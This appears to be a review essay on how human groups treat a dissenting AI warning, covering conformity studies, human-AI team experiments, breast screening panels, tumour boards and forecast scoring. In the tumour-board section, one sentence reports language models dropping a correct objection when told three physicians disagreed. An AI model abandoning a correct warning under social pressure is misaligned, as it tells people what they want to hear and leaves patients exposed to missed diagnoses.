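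### How human dissenters influence a group

In another version of Asch's experiment, one other person in the room gave the right answer, and participants conformed only about a quarter as often as they did when everyone else gave the same wrong answer. Conformity also fell sharply when that person disagreed with the majority but gave an answer even further from the truth. But if the ally joined the majority partway through, participants then conformed about as often as if they had never had one.

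An AI's warning may therefore matter most to a group member who already has doubts. For example, a nurse who thinks a patient looks unwell is alone in disagreeing with two physicians until the warning appears. If the AI is a chat assistant and drops its warning when the senior physician objects, she may be as isolated as before.

The French psychologist Serge Moscovici studied how a minority can influence people who have no doubts. In a 1969 experiment, he and his colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom worked for the researchers and called the slides green. The other four said "green" in about 8% of their answers when the two said it every time, but in only about 1% when the two said it in two-thirds of trials. Moscovici concluded that minorities gain influence by being consistent, which others take as a sign of conviction. The effect was small, though, and in a 1976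 study, Moscovici and Elisabeth Lage found that a single consistent dissenter had far less influence than a consistent pair.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argued that dissent can improve a group's thinking even if nobody adopts the dissenter's view. In an experiment she published with Julianne Kwan in 1987, people looked for words in strings of letters. Some learned that one other person had first noticed a word spelled backwards, while others learned that most of their group had. Those who heard about the majority mostly read backwards too, while those who heard about the lone person searched in several directions and found more words. By the same reasoning, an AI's sepsis warning that the whole team rejects could still be useful if it prompts someone to measure the patient's blood pressure again.

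The team's opinion does not affect a risk score, so the score can easily stay consistent. But this consistency may impress people less than a colleague's would. A colleague who holds out against three others risks annoying them and losing their respect, so they may assume she has good reasons. Software takes no such risk, and a score that stays high for hours may just look like a fault. The AI also lacks a senior colleague's standing, and nobody needs to stay on good terms with it. However, embarrassment will not stop it from giving a warning.

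Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, tested AI dissenters in a study of 905 people. Participants discussed a problem online for ten minutes in groups of three. In some groups, one member was an AI instructed to challenge the others. One problem was to rank salvaged items by how useful they would be after a crash in a freezing wilderness. People ranked the items alone before and after the discussion. Those who had talked with one person and one contrarian AI improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more than those in all-human groups.

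This fits Nemeth's argument, but people who had talked with two supportive AIs also improved more than the all-human groups, so disagreement may not explain the gain. Contrarian AIs did not produce this gain in a creative task or an ethical one. They also lowered the rated quality of the discussion and psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished. Participants recognised AI teammates only 31% of the time, so most thought they were dealing with a difficult person. The contrarian AIs used more negative and moralising language than people did, so a politely worded warning might do less harm.

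### When the group sees the AI's view first

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared groups with individuals in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* They asked 326 US crowd workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each case came with a short profile of the defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used. Everyone first practised alone with feedback, which showed them that the program was often wrong. Then 93 people judged six more cases alone, while the other 233 judged six cases in 92 groups. Group members discussed each case in a chat window and had to agree on an answer.

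| | 93 individuals | 92 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed with it when it was wrong (overreliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right (underreliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Final answer was correct | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. If agreeing with the AI counts as accepting its advice, discrimination (d′) was 0.26 for individuals and 0.24 for groups, so groups were no better at telling good advice from bad. Response bias (c) was −0.20 for individuals and −0.59 for groups, so groups were more inclined to accept advice of either kind.

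Agreeing with the AI more often did little to improve the groups' accuracy because the AI was right about only 57% of the defendants in the pool. In 100 such cases, this would gain about seven correct answers and lose six or seven. If the AI had been right 85% of the time, the same change would have gained about 11 and lost about two.

Every chat opened with a bot message stating the AI's prediction, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Some members worked out their own view and then cited the AI's prediction as support. Others used it as a tie-breaker. One wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Some groups never mentioned the prediction.

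Tie-breaking alone could explain most of the difference between groups and individuals. Chiang and colleagues planned groups of three, but dropouts left them with 49 groups of three and 43 pairs. Suppose each member would have agreed with the AI 60% of the time, as individuals did, and members formed their views independently. If groups of three followed their majority, they would agree with the AI 65% of the time. If pairs followed the AI whenever they were split, they would agree with it 84% of the time. The average across all groups would be 74%, close to the actual 73%.

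The same calculation gives overreliance of 65% and underreliance of 23%, close to the observed figures of 68% and 24%. The match may be a coincidence, since members' views were probably not independent. But the calculation shows that a group can rely on an AI more than individuals do even if no member trusts it more.

When an AI's warning contradicts a unanimous group, there is no tie for it to break. These groups saw the AI's view before they had formed a consensus, and their members probably often disagreed with one another. On 80% of the cases in a pilot study without the AI, at least a fifth of people disagreed with the majority. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a group that has already agreed would respond to the same prediction.

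Groups sometimes overruled the AI, and when they were right to do so, their members were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 compared with 3.81 on a five-point scale). In one group, a member repeated the AI's prediction that the defendant would reoffend. Another objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was as a juvenile, and the rest quickly agreed. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups follow the AI when members hold weak, conflicting opinions, but reject it when one member strongly disagrees with it. If so, one confident physician could be enough to make a group reject a warning, whether or not the confidence is justified.

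Two other results suggest that groups did not simply defer to COMPAS. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, but groups were only 1.8 points less accurate, even though COMPAS is biased against Black defendants. In an exploratory analysis, the 13 groups whose members differed most in how they weighed race and the seriousness of the charge agreed with COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups. Those 13 groups were no more accurate than the others.

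The comparison has some weaknesses. The split was not entirely random, because 22 of the 93 people who worked alone had been assigned to a group that never formed. The group members were also anonymous strangers with little expertise. People who work together and know one another might care less about what a program predicts, or be more reluctant to contradict a senior colleague.

### Giving the AI an equal vote

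An organisation could try to give an AI more standing by making it a full member of the group. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) did this in *Competent but Rigid*, where 20 English teachers in China worked in pairs with an AI to rank three student essays. The teachers and the AI first judged the essays separately, then presented their rankings in random order, discussed them and voted. Each teacher had therefore formed an opinion before hearing the AI's, but the pair had not yet agreed on a joint ranking.

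The AI's scores and the sentences it quoted to support them came from a real model. A hidden researcher controlled when the AI spoke and selected its replies under fixed rules. After about five seconds of silence, the AI could ask a teacher about a difference between their scores. It changed its ranking only if it had been unsure of that ranking and both teachers agreed to the change.

Teachers valued the AI's opinion and thought it could make the decision fairer and more objective, but they gave it a secondary role because it could not fully follow the discussion or build on what they said. Moscovici saw consistency as a strength in a minority, but to these teachers the AI seemed unable to take in their arguments. In pilot sessions, people had found the AI aggressive when it simply stated its conclusions, so Zheng and colleagues made it say when it was unsure.

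An equal vote also gives an AI less power than it seems to. If the two teachers agree, they win however the AI votes, so its vote can't help a warning that contradicts them both. If they disagree, the AI can break the tie by siding with one of them, as in many of the chat groups.

### Discussing the problem before seeing the AI's answer

In the sepsis case, the team agrees before the warning arrives. Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared this order with its reverse in a very small study, *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. Teams of four master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that gave 13 correct answers and six wrong ones, each with an explanation. All the students first answered alone. Some teams then discussed the puzzle and agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's answer before their discussion. The text mentions six teams,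 but the results imply seven, four of which discussed the puzzles before seeing the AI's answers.

| Share of puzzles solved | Discussion first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own answers, weighted by confidence | 50% | 58% |
| Team's answer before seeing the AI's | 58% | – |
| Team's final answer | 75% | 79% |

The AI alone was right 68% of the time, and students who worked with it individually were right 69% of the time. Teams did better than either in both orders.

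The teams that discussed first were still willing to change their minds. Their wrong answers fell from 38 to 32 out of 76 during the discussion, then to 19 after they saw the AI's answers, a further drop of 41%. Most of their improvement therefore came after the AI's answers appeared, although the paper calls deliberation with peers the most powerful booster of human performance. The teams also had another minute to talk at that stage, so the AI may not account for all of the later improvement.

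Teams that discussed a puzzle before seeing the AI's advice followed fewer wrong suggestions than teams that saw the advice first, but they also rejected more correct ones. Natali and colleagues suspect that discussing the puzzle first made teams stick to their shared answer. But the discussion-first teams had one minute to consider the advice, while the AI-first teams had two. The AI-first teams also started eight percentage points ahead and finished four ahead, so the results do not show which order is better.

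Logic puzzles also give the AI an advantage that it lacks in the sepsis case, because a student who reads its explanation can often test the proposed solution immediately. A team has little reason to defend an answer it can see is wrong, but it might be much less willing to abandon its consensus when nobody can check the AI's answer.

### Facts that only one member knows

A group may also reach the wrong answer because its members never put together what they know. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Researchers give some facts to everyone and each of the others to only one person, so the best option looks poor to each member until they share their facts. Groups often fail because they bargain over the preferences they arrived with and talk mostly about what everyone already knows. People also give less weight to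 a fact that nobody else can confirm.

*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) used such a task with 215 students in 81 teams. Each team had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Gamma was the best candidate, with the most good points and the fewest bad ones, but each person's information sheet made the other three look better.

| Candidate | On one sheet | On two sheets combined | On all three sheets combined |
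|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 3 good, 3 bad | 5 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
| Each of the others | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Participants had ten minutes to memorise their sheets. They each named a preferred candidate and then talked face to face for up to half an hour. Some teams had three people. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, based on GPT-3.5, which had the information from all three sheets. A third set of teams had two people and Alex, which had the third sheet. Nobody told the teams how much information Alex had.

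| | Three people, no AI | Three people, AI with all the facts | Two people, AI with one sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Facts from single sheets that came up in discussion | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

A team that picked at random would have chosen Gamma 25% of the time.

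The fully informed AI recommended Gamma, which often contradicted the people it advised because their sheets favoured other candidates. Most teams accepted its recommendation, and they were about as likely to choose Gamma whether or not any member had preferred Gamma beforehand. This is encouraging evidence that a group will accept a correct minority warning. But a hospital team may lack two conditions that these teams had. Each fact Alex listed had been on somebody's sheet, so a member who remembered it could confirm it. The members also had to give up only their individual preferences, because they had not yet made a joint decision.

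The partly informed AI recommended a wrong candidate because its one sheet was as misleading as everyone else's. Teams were right to reject its choice, but its facts were still useful. If two people shared everything on their own sheets, Gamma would be slightly ahead, and adding the AI's sheet would make that lead much clearer. Teams discussed the AI's facts more than those on the other sheets and often questioned its answers. Yet they chose Gamma no more often than teams without an AI, and the eight that did each had a member who had preferred Gamma from the start.

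Zercher and colleagues suggest that teams distrusted Alex because nobody could confirm the facts that only it had. Participants rated the partly informed AI as less trustworthy than the fully informed one (3.21 versus 3.47 out of 5). But the partly informed AI also gave a wrong recommendation, and its teams had one fewer person, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. A better test would give the AI facts that nobody else has and make its recommendation correct.

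Groups can at least consider an AI's facts separately from its conclusion. Suppose the sepsis warning draws on a blood result from the previous evening that none of the three clinicians has seen. Even if they have good reasons to think the patient does not have sepsis, they should look at the result before they send her home.

### When several AIs disagree

Tsuchiya and Baba studied how people respond when AI systems contradict one another, in experiments with 348 participants in Japan. Each participant decided alone, so the results are not about groups of people. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

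The table shows how often participants switched to the answer that most of the AIs gave, in cases where their own first answer was different.

| The AIs' opinions | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agree | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Two against one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

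Each question had only two possible answers, so any AI that dissented from the majority agreed with the participant. It was in the same position as the ally in Asch's experiment, where people with an ally were less likely to give in. In the five-AI panels, the effect of one dissenter was statistically significant for reoffending and dating but not for income.

A dissenting AI made people less willing to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. When three AIs unanimously gave a wrong answer about someone's income, participants who had started out right kept their answer 21% of the time. When one of the three dissented, they kept it 60% of the time. But dissent also reduced how often participants accepted a correct majority's answer, from 90% to 46%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

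In two of the tasks, participants made more accurate decisions with advice from three AIs than from one. Accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not improve accuracy, and participants became less confident. Some said disagreement among the AIs confused them.

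People had good reason to follow unanimous advice, because the AIs were more often right when they all agreed. The researchers did not control when the AIs agreed, so the unanimous cases may have been easier. The difference in switching therefore reflects more than social pressure. But the AIs had all learned from the same 500 examples, so five AIs agreeing did not amount to five independent opinions.

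If a team has already agreed to send a patient home, a second AI could make a correct warning easier to dismiss. When one system warns of sepsis and another gives a low score, the low score supports the team's decision, and the team may stop investigating. This is a guess based on how individuals behaved, and a team might instead order a test because the systems disagree.

Making an AI look more like a colleague may not give it more influence. Tsuchiya and Baba gave some participants three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. This did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how accurate they were. Zercher and colleagues introduced an AI called Alex as part of the team, but participants still saw it more as a tool than a teammate.

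## Cancer screening panels and tumour boards

In breast screening programmes, panels of radiologists have reviewed thousands of cases that only an AI had flagged. The panellists are specialists deciding about real patients, whereas most experiments on group discussion use strangers and students. Further tests show whether the women the panels call back have cancer. Screening is therefore close to a natural test of how an expert group treats a minority warning.

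### Double reading and the consensus meeting

In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram separately, because either may miss a cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German system. If either reader finds a mammogram suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist hold a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. In the study, about 15% of recalled women had cancer. Britain has a similar step called arbitration. Some centres use it only when the readers disagree, and others use it for every woman whom either reader would recall.

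An AI can join the two radiologists as a third independent reader. If it flags a mammogram that both radiologists called normal, the panel has received a minority warning. The radiologists formed their views before seeing the AI's, but separately, so the panel has no joint conclusion to defend.

### Flags from the AI alone

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women screened in 2021 and 2022, used an AI in this way. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) reports what the panel did with each combination of flags. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

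| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 9.7 |
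| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 28.3 |

The panel recalled women about three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had. Yet cancer was about six times as common among the women recalled on the AI's flag alone as among those recalled on a radiologist's. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers think this suggests that radiologists rely less on an AI than on a colleague, and that panels may therefore recall too few of the women an AI flags. One woman recalled on the AI's flag alone was 55 and had a 9-millimetre invasive cancer that had already reached a lymph node.

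Comparing lone flags is not quite fair to the panel, though. When only the AI flags a mammogram, two radiologists have called it normal, but when only one radiologist flags it, the other radiologist and the AI have called it normal. A panel that trusts radiologists more than software will recall fewer women in the first case, even if it gives the software some weight. A radiologist who attends the meeting, as the readers do in Germany, can also explain what worried her.

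The panel took the AI's flags into account. Among women flagged by one radiologist, the panel recalled 38.6% of those the AI had also flagged and 14.2% of those it had not. Among women flagged by two radiologists, the figures were 82.6% and 57.2%. Some of this difference may be because the AI flagged the mammograms that looked worse to everybody.

The 22% is an average for the women the panel recalled, presumably those whose mammograms looked most suspicious, so it also doesn't show that the panel should have recalled more women on the AI's word. That depends on the women it came closest to recalling, whose chance of cancer could be anywhere from zero to about 22%. If the other 1,800 women were all healthy, the panel was right not to recall them. But a few missed cancers could change that conclusion. Had the panel recalled 14.2% of the whole group, it would have recalled about 182 more women,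 and six cancers among them would have matched the yield from a single radiologist's flags.

The table is better evidence that the panel gave too little weight to the AI not flagging a woman. The panel recalled 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged, and 18 of them (2.9%) had cancer. It recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. By the threshold rule given earlier, these recalls are worthwhile on average only if missing a cancer is at least 39 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

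The low recall rate after lone AI flags may have causes other than distrust. AuntMinnie quotes the researchers' caution that these mammograms may contain signs "that are less obvious for a radiologist". If so, the panel may have been willing to believe the AI but unable to see what it had detected.

### Panels in Scotland and Germany

In two more studies, panels reviewed cases that only the AI had flagged. In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026) revealed the AI's opinion only after the usual readers had made their final decision not to recall a woman. Two or three people then reviewed the case again. In Germany, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026) sent the AI's flags to the ordinary consensus conference. The German figures in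 the table are the results of double reading plus AI minus those of double reading alone.

| Flagged by the AI alone | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (Dembrower and colleagues) | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| Scotland (de Vries and colleagues) | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 (20%) | 0.8 |
| Germany (Lehnen and colleagues) | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 (7%) | 1.2 |

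The German panel recalled women about four times as often as the other two, but it found only slightly more cancers per flag. This suggests that the Swedish and Scottish panels did not miss large numbers of cancers that further tests would have found, but the evidence is weak because the studies used different AI systems and each study found few cancers. The systems also differed in how readily they raised a flag, with lone AI flags covering about 3% of the women in Sweden, 6% in Germany and 12% in Scotland.

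The Scottish reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the flagged cases. They recalled 0.8% of the women in these quick reviews and 31% of those whose review took more than two minutes. The quick reviews were not necessarily careless, since an obvious false alarm takes little time to dismiss, and three of the 11 cancers came from the quickest reviews. The reviewers explained just over half of their dismissals by saying that the breast had not noticeably changed since the previous mammogram. But four of the 11 women with cancer had already been cleared once by arbitration, so a second look prompted by the AI did sometimes reverse a group's decision.

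Even a correct flag may not help the woman. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some might never have caused harm. The AI also missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type.

### Following the women who were not recalled

To judge whether a panel was right to reject a warning, researchers have to follow the women it did not recall. The Swedish and Scottish teams planned to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms to avoid the wait.

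The study covered 45,602 women from two London screening centres and checked who had developed cancer within 39 months. One version of the screening process kept the first radiologist's original opinion but replaced the second reader's with that of an AI made by Google. The other kept both human opinions. Twenty-two specialists, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. They looked at the mammograms, and any from the previous round, before seeing the AI's marks and the first reader's notes. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

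The pairs overruled the AI's call for a recall 2,400 times. They were right in 2,307 cases and wrong in 93, so about 3.9% of these women had a cancer that came to light within 39 months. By the threshold rule, rejecting these warnings was justified on average if a missed cancer is less than about 25 times as bad as a needless recall. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI was right only by luck: it had marked only the wrong place, and a recall to investigate that spot might not have found the cancer. Leaving out those 36 cases and the nine with no known location lowers the share to about 2%.

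But the pairs' decisions removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. A larger companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that the AI alone detected 54% of cancers that emerged within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader. In the arbitration study, 371 women had cancers that the original screening had missed. The table shows how many of these women's cancers each process detected, calculated from the published percentages.

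| Cancers missed by the original screening | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 51 | 124 |
| Still recalled after arbitration | 21 (41%) | 31 (25%) |

Including the AI more than doubled the number of these cancers that somebody flagged, but after arbitration there were only ten more recalls than in the all-human process. Across all cancers, final sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, which is not a clear difference.

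The pairs had some reasons to doubt the AI. They knew it did not compare a mammogram with earlier ones. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the cancers they wrongly dismissed, compared with 51% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI version. They may have seen no change and concluded that the AI had flagged something harmless. The AI also made an average of 1.27 false marks per dismissed cancer, compared with 0.52 per woman with cancer overall, and a reader who sees it mark two harmless spots may discount its third mark. The AI showed only boxes on the image, without a score or reason. Warren and colleagues suggest displaying its confidence and the type of abnormality it has detected, but did not test whether this would help.

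None of these studies shows whether a panel would have treated the same flag differently had it come from a person. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, came closer to testing this, though with individual radiologists. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, each already marked by a randomly chosen first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and, judging by the published counts, none from a radiologist.

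This looks like extra suspicion of the machine, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. The radiologists rejected 63% of its false marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless lumps. The same experiment gives better evidence that the source matters, because it also randomised whether radiologists knew if a person or the AI had read the mammogram first. Those who knew corrected 19.1% of wrong first readings, compared with 13.6% for those who did not.

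### The German safety net

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI's warnings went to individual radiologists before any panel met. The radiologist first read the mammogram without the AI's marks. If she called it normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to accept or reject the suggestion.

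| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Women with at least one reading in the AI software | 260,739 | – |
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert appeared because the radiologist had called it normal | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist changed her mind | 1,077 | 48% |
| Panel recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Tests confirmed cancer | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts, and panels then recalled about half of those women. About 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 1% of lone AI flags in the three studies above. One reason is that the safety net was much more selective, rating 1.5% of mammograms as highly suspicious, while the Swedish AI flagged 5.5%. The alert also contradicted only one radiologist, and it may not always have been a minority warning, because the second reader may sometimes have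 found the same mammogram suspicious.

For the same reason, the 204 cancers may overstate what the safety net added. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed them, but the published counts do not show how many of them the second radiologist had also flagged. The study's main comparison does support a benefit. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, while recalling slightly fewer women. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000, which is most of the 1.0 difference.

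When the study appeared, nobody knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer. The radiologists were right to reject the alerts if few of the women had cancer, but the 48% acceptance rate would indicate underreliance if many did. The researchers planned to find out after two to three years of follow-up.

The AI and the radiologists also disagreed in the other direction. The software tagged about 59% of mammograms in the AI group as normal, but 8,032 of these still went to a consensus conference because a radiologist found them suspicious. Panels recalled 1,905 of the women, and 20 of them (1%) had cancer. The recalls benefited those 20 women, but as in Sweden, panels recalled many women whom the AI had not flagged and found few cancers among them.

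Radiologists could also avoid the alerts altogether. The "normal" tags were visible in the list of cases before anyone opened a mammogram, and some radiologists read the tagged cases in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, where no alert could appear. Their reasons seem to have been mostly practical, since the AI software lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study and didn't share notes well with colleagues' programs. As a result, the radiologists often could not receive an alert in the cases where one was most likely. Radiologists using the AI software also did not judge cases entirely without its help, because a missing tag was already a hint.

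### Why the MASAI average hides disagreements

The strongest evidence that AI helps screening as a whole comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI sorted mammograms by risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read each one, and marked suspicious findings for them.

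Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. That 12% difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its main aim. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI support.

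These are averages for a whole way of working, and radiologists could have produced them by responding to the AI in very different ways. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer. At the trial's rates, standard reading finds cancer in 738 of them and AI-supported reading in 805, a gain of 67. The AI's marks might have alerted radiologists to 67 cancers they would have missed and never misled them. Or the marks might have alerted them to 167 such cancers, while the absence of marks led them to overlook 100 others they would have found. Sensitivity is the same in both cases, but in the second, radiologists have a serious problem with relying too much on the AI. Something like the second case is possible, because radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the simulated mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Part of the gain may also have come from the sorting, which gave high-risk mammograms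 a second reader.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know what each radiologist thought before seeing the AI's marks, and the trial's design did not require recording this. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto that her team is running the same AI on the standard group's mammograms. The team can then check whether radiologists with AI support missed fewer cancers among the mammograms the AI rated high-risk, and raised fewer false alarms among those it rated low-risk. The comparison would show where the benefit arose, but not how often a radiologist or a panel rejected a correct warning.

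### Tumour boards and Watson for Oncology

A tumour board is a meeting of cancer specialists who agree on how to treat a patient. It resembles the group in the sepsis case more closely than a screening panel does, because its members discuss the patient and reach one decision. But its decisions are harder to check than a screening panel's. A biopsy can show whether a mark on a mammogram was cancer, but a patient receives only one course of treatment, so nobody learns how she would have done on a different one.

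Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, was the best-known attempt to advise tumour boards by machine. It used information from a patient's records to sort possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies, with 2,463 patients in total, that compared its advice with the decisions of specialist teams.

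Studies of this kind measure concordance, the share of cases in which the machine and the board agree. They usually count a case as agreement if Watson either recommended the board's choice or listed it as worth considering. Disagreement is therefore rare when the machine lists several acceptable options. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, lists a study of advanced lung cancer by You and colleagues in which concordance was 85%. Watson had recommended the medical team's choice for only 35% of patients, and had listed it as worth considering for another 51%.

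In an early study, Watson and a board of 12 to 15 oncologists separately considered 638 patients with breast cancer. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* reports that they agreed in 90% of cases overall, in nearly 80% of cases where the cancer had not spread and in 45% where it had. Both of the last two figures are below 90%, so they presumably use a stricter definition of agreement than the overall figure. They still suggest that Watson and the board disagreed most about advanced disease.

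High concordance does not show that Watson was right or would have been a useful dissenter. Suppose a board chooses the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients, and Watson agrees with the board in 90 cases. Watson was right in 70 cases if the board was right in all ten disagreements, and in 90 if Watson was right in all ten. Concordance is 90% either way. It also counts every disagreement against Watson, although a correct minority warning can only occur in a disagreement.

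Comparing patients' survival does not easily solve the problem. The systematic review also lists a study of stomach cancer by Tian and colleagues, in which Watson agreed with the board for 77% of stage I patients and 48% of stage IV patients. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice therefore tended to have less advanced cancer, and they would probably have lived longer whatever Watson had advised. Researchers would at least need to compare patients at the same stage.

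Blind ratings are a fairer test because they do not require assuming that the clinicians were right, although they still rely on expert opinion. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (2021), Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues paired the treatments clinicians had chosen with Watson's options and hid the source of each. An expert panel then rated how acceptable each treatment was.

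Concordance also doesn't measure whether a board would change its plan. In the breast cancer study, the board and Watson didn't see each other's recommendations, so the board never had to respond to a contrary one. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, a Korean study of advanced stomach cancer, is less clear. It reports that the board referred to Watson's options when making its final decision, but also that the board had already recommended treatments for all the patients when Watson analysed them. The agreement it measured could therefore predate any influence Watson had.

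To study minority warnings, researchers would need a judge-advisor experiment in which the board makes a plan, sees the AI's advice, and can then revise the plan. The share of plans that changed would not show whether the board was deciding better or was just more easily led. Outside specialists would also have to rate the old and new plans without knowing which one the AI had proposed, much as the panel did in the study by Suwanvecho and colleagues. Tests of language models need the same design, and the model should commit to its plan before it learns the board's. Otherwise it may drop a correct objection, as the models tested by Zhu and colleagues often did when told that three physicians disagreed.

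## Forecasters who receive a contrary machine forecast

Forecasters usually find out whether an event happened, whereas a tumour board never learns how its patient would have done on the other treatment. If a team gives an event a 10% chance and an AI gives it 30%, the outcome is evidence for one or the other. Researchers can therefore measure how useful a machine's contrary advice was more directly in forecasting than in most medicine. Most of their evidence comes from individuals or from crowds whose separate forecasts were combined, and much less comes from teams that reached a forecast together.

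### Scoring a disagreement

The Brier score for a single question is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet real money on events. Good Judgment, which published the comparison, sells superforecasters' forecasts. The day before the US elections in November 2026, the superforecasters gave the Democrat in Iowa's Senate race a 52% chance of winning, while Polymarket's price implied 43%. The Democrat won, so the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23 and the market scored (1 − 0.43)² = 0.32, where lower is better. Across 16 races, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and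 the market averaged 0.101, assuming that the Democrat also won in Alaska, which was still too close to call.

One race proves little, because events with a 43% chance happen nearly half the time. Sixteen races are not independent tests either, since a national swing affects all of them. Suppose a team gives each of several unrelated events a 10% chance, an AI gives each 30%, and 30% is correct. It would take about 84 such disagreements before the AI's average lead was twice its standard error, a common standard for ruling out luck. If 10% is correct, it would take about 36 for the team's lead to meet the same standard.

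The Brier score also penalises exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.25, a worse result. Tuning an AI to this score therefore does not reward overstated warnings.

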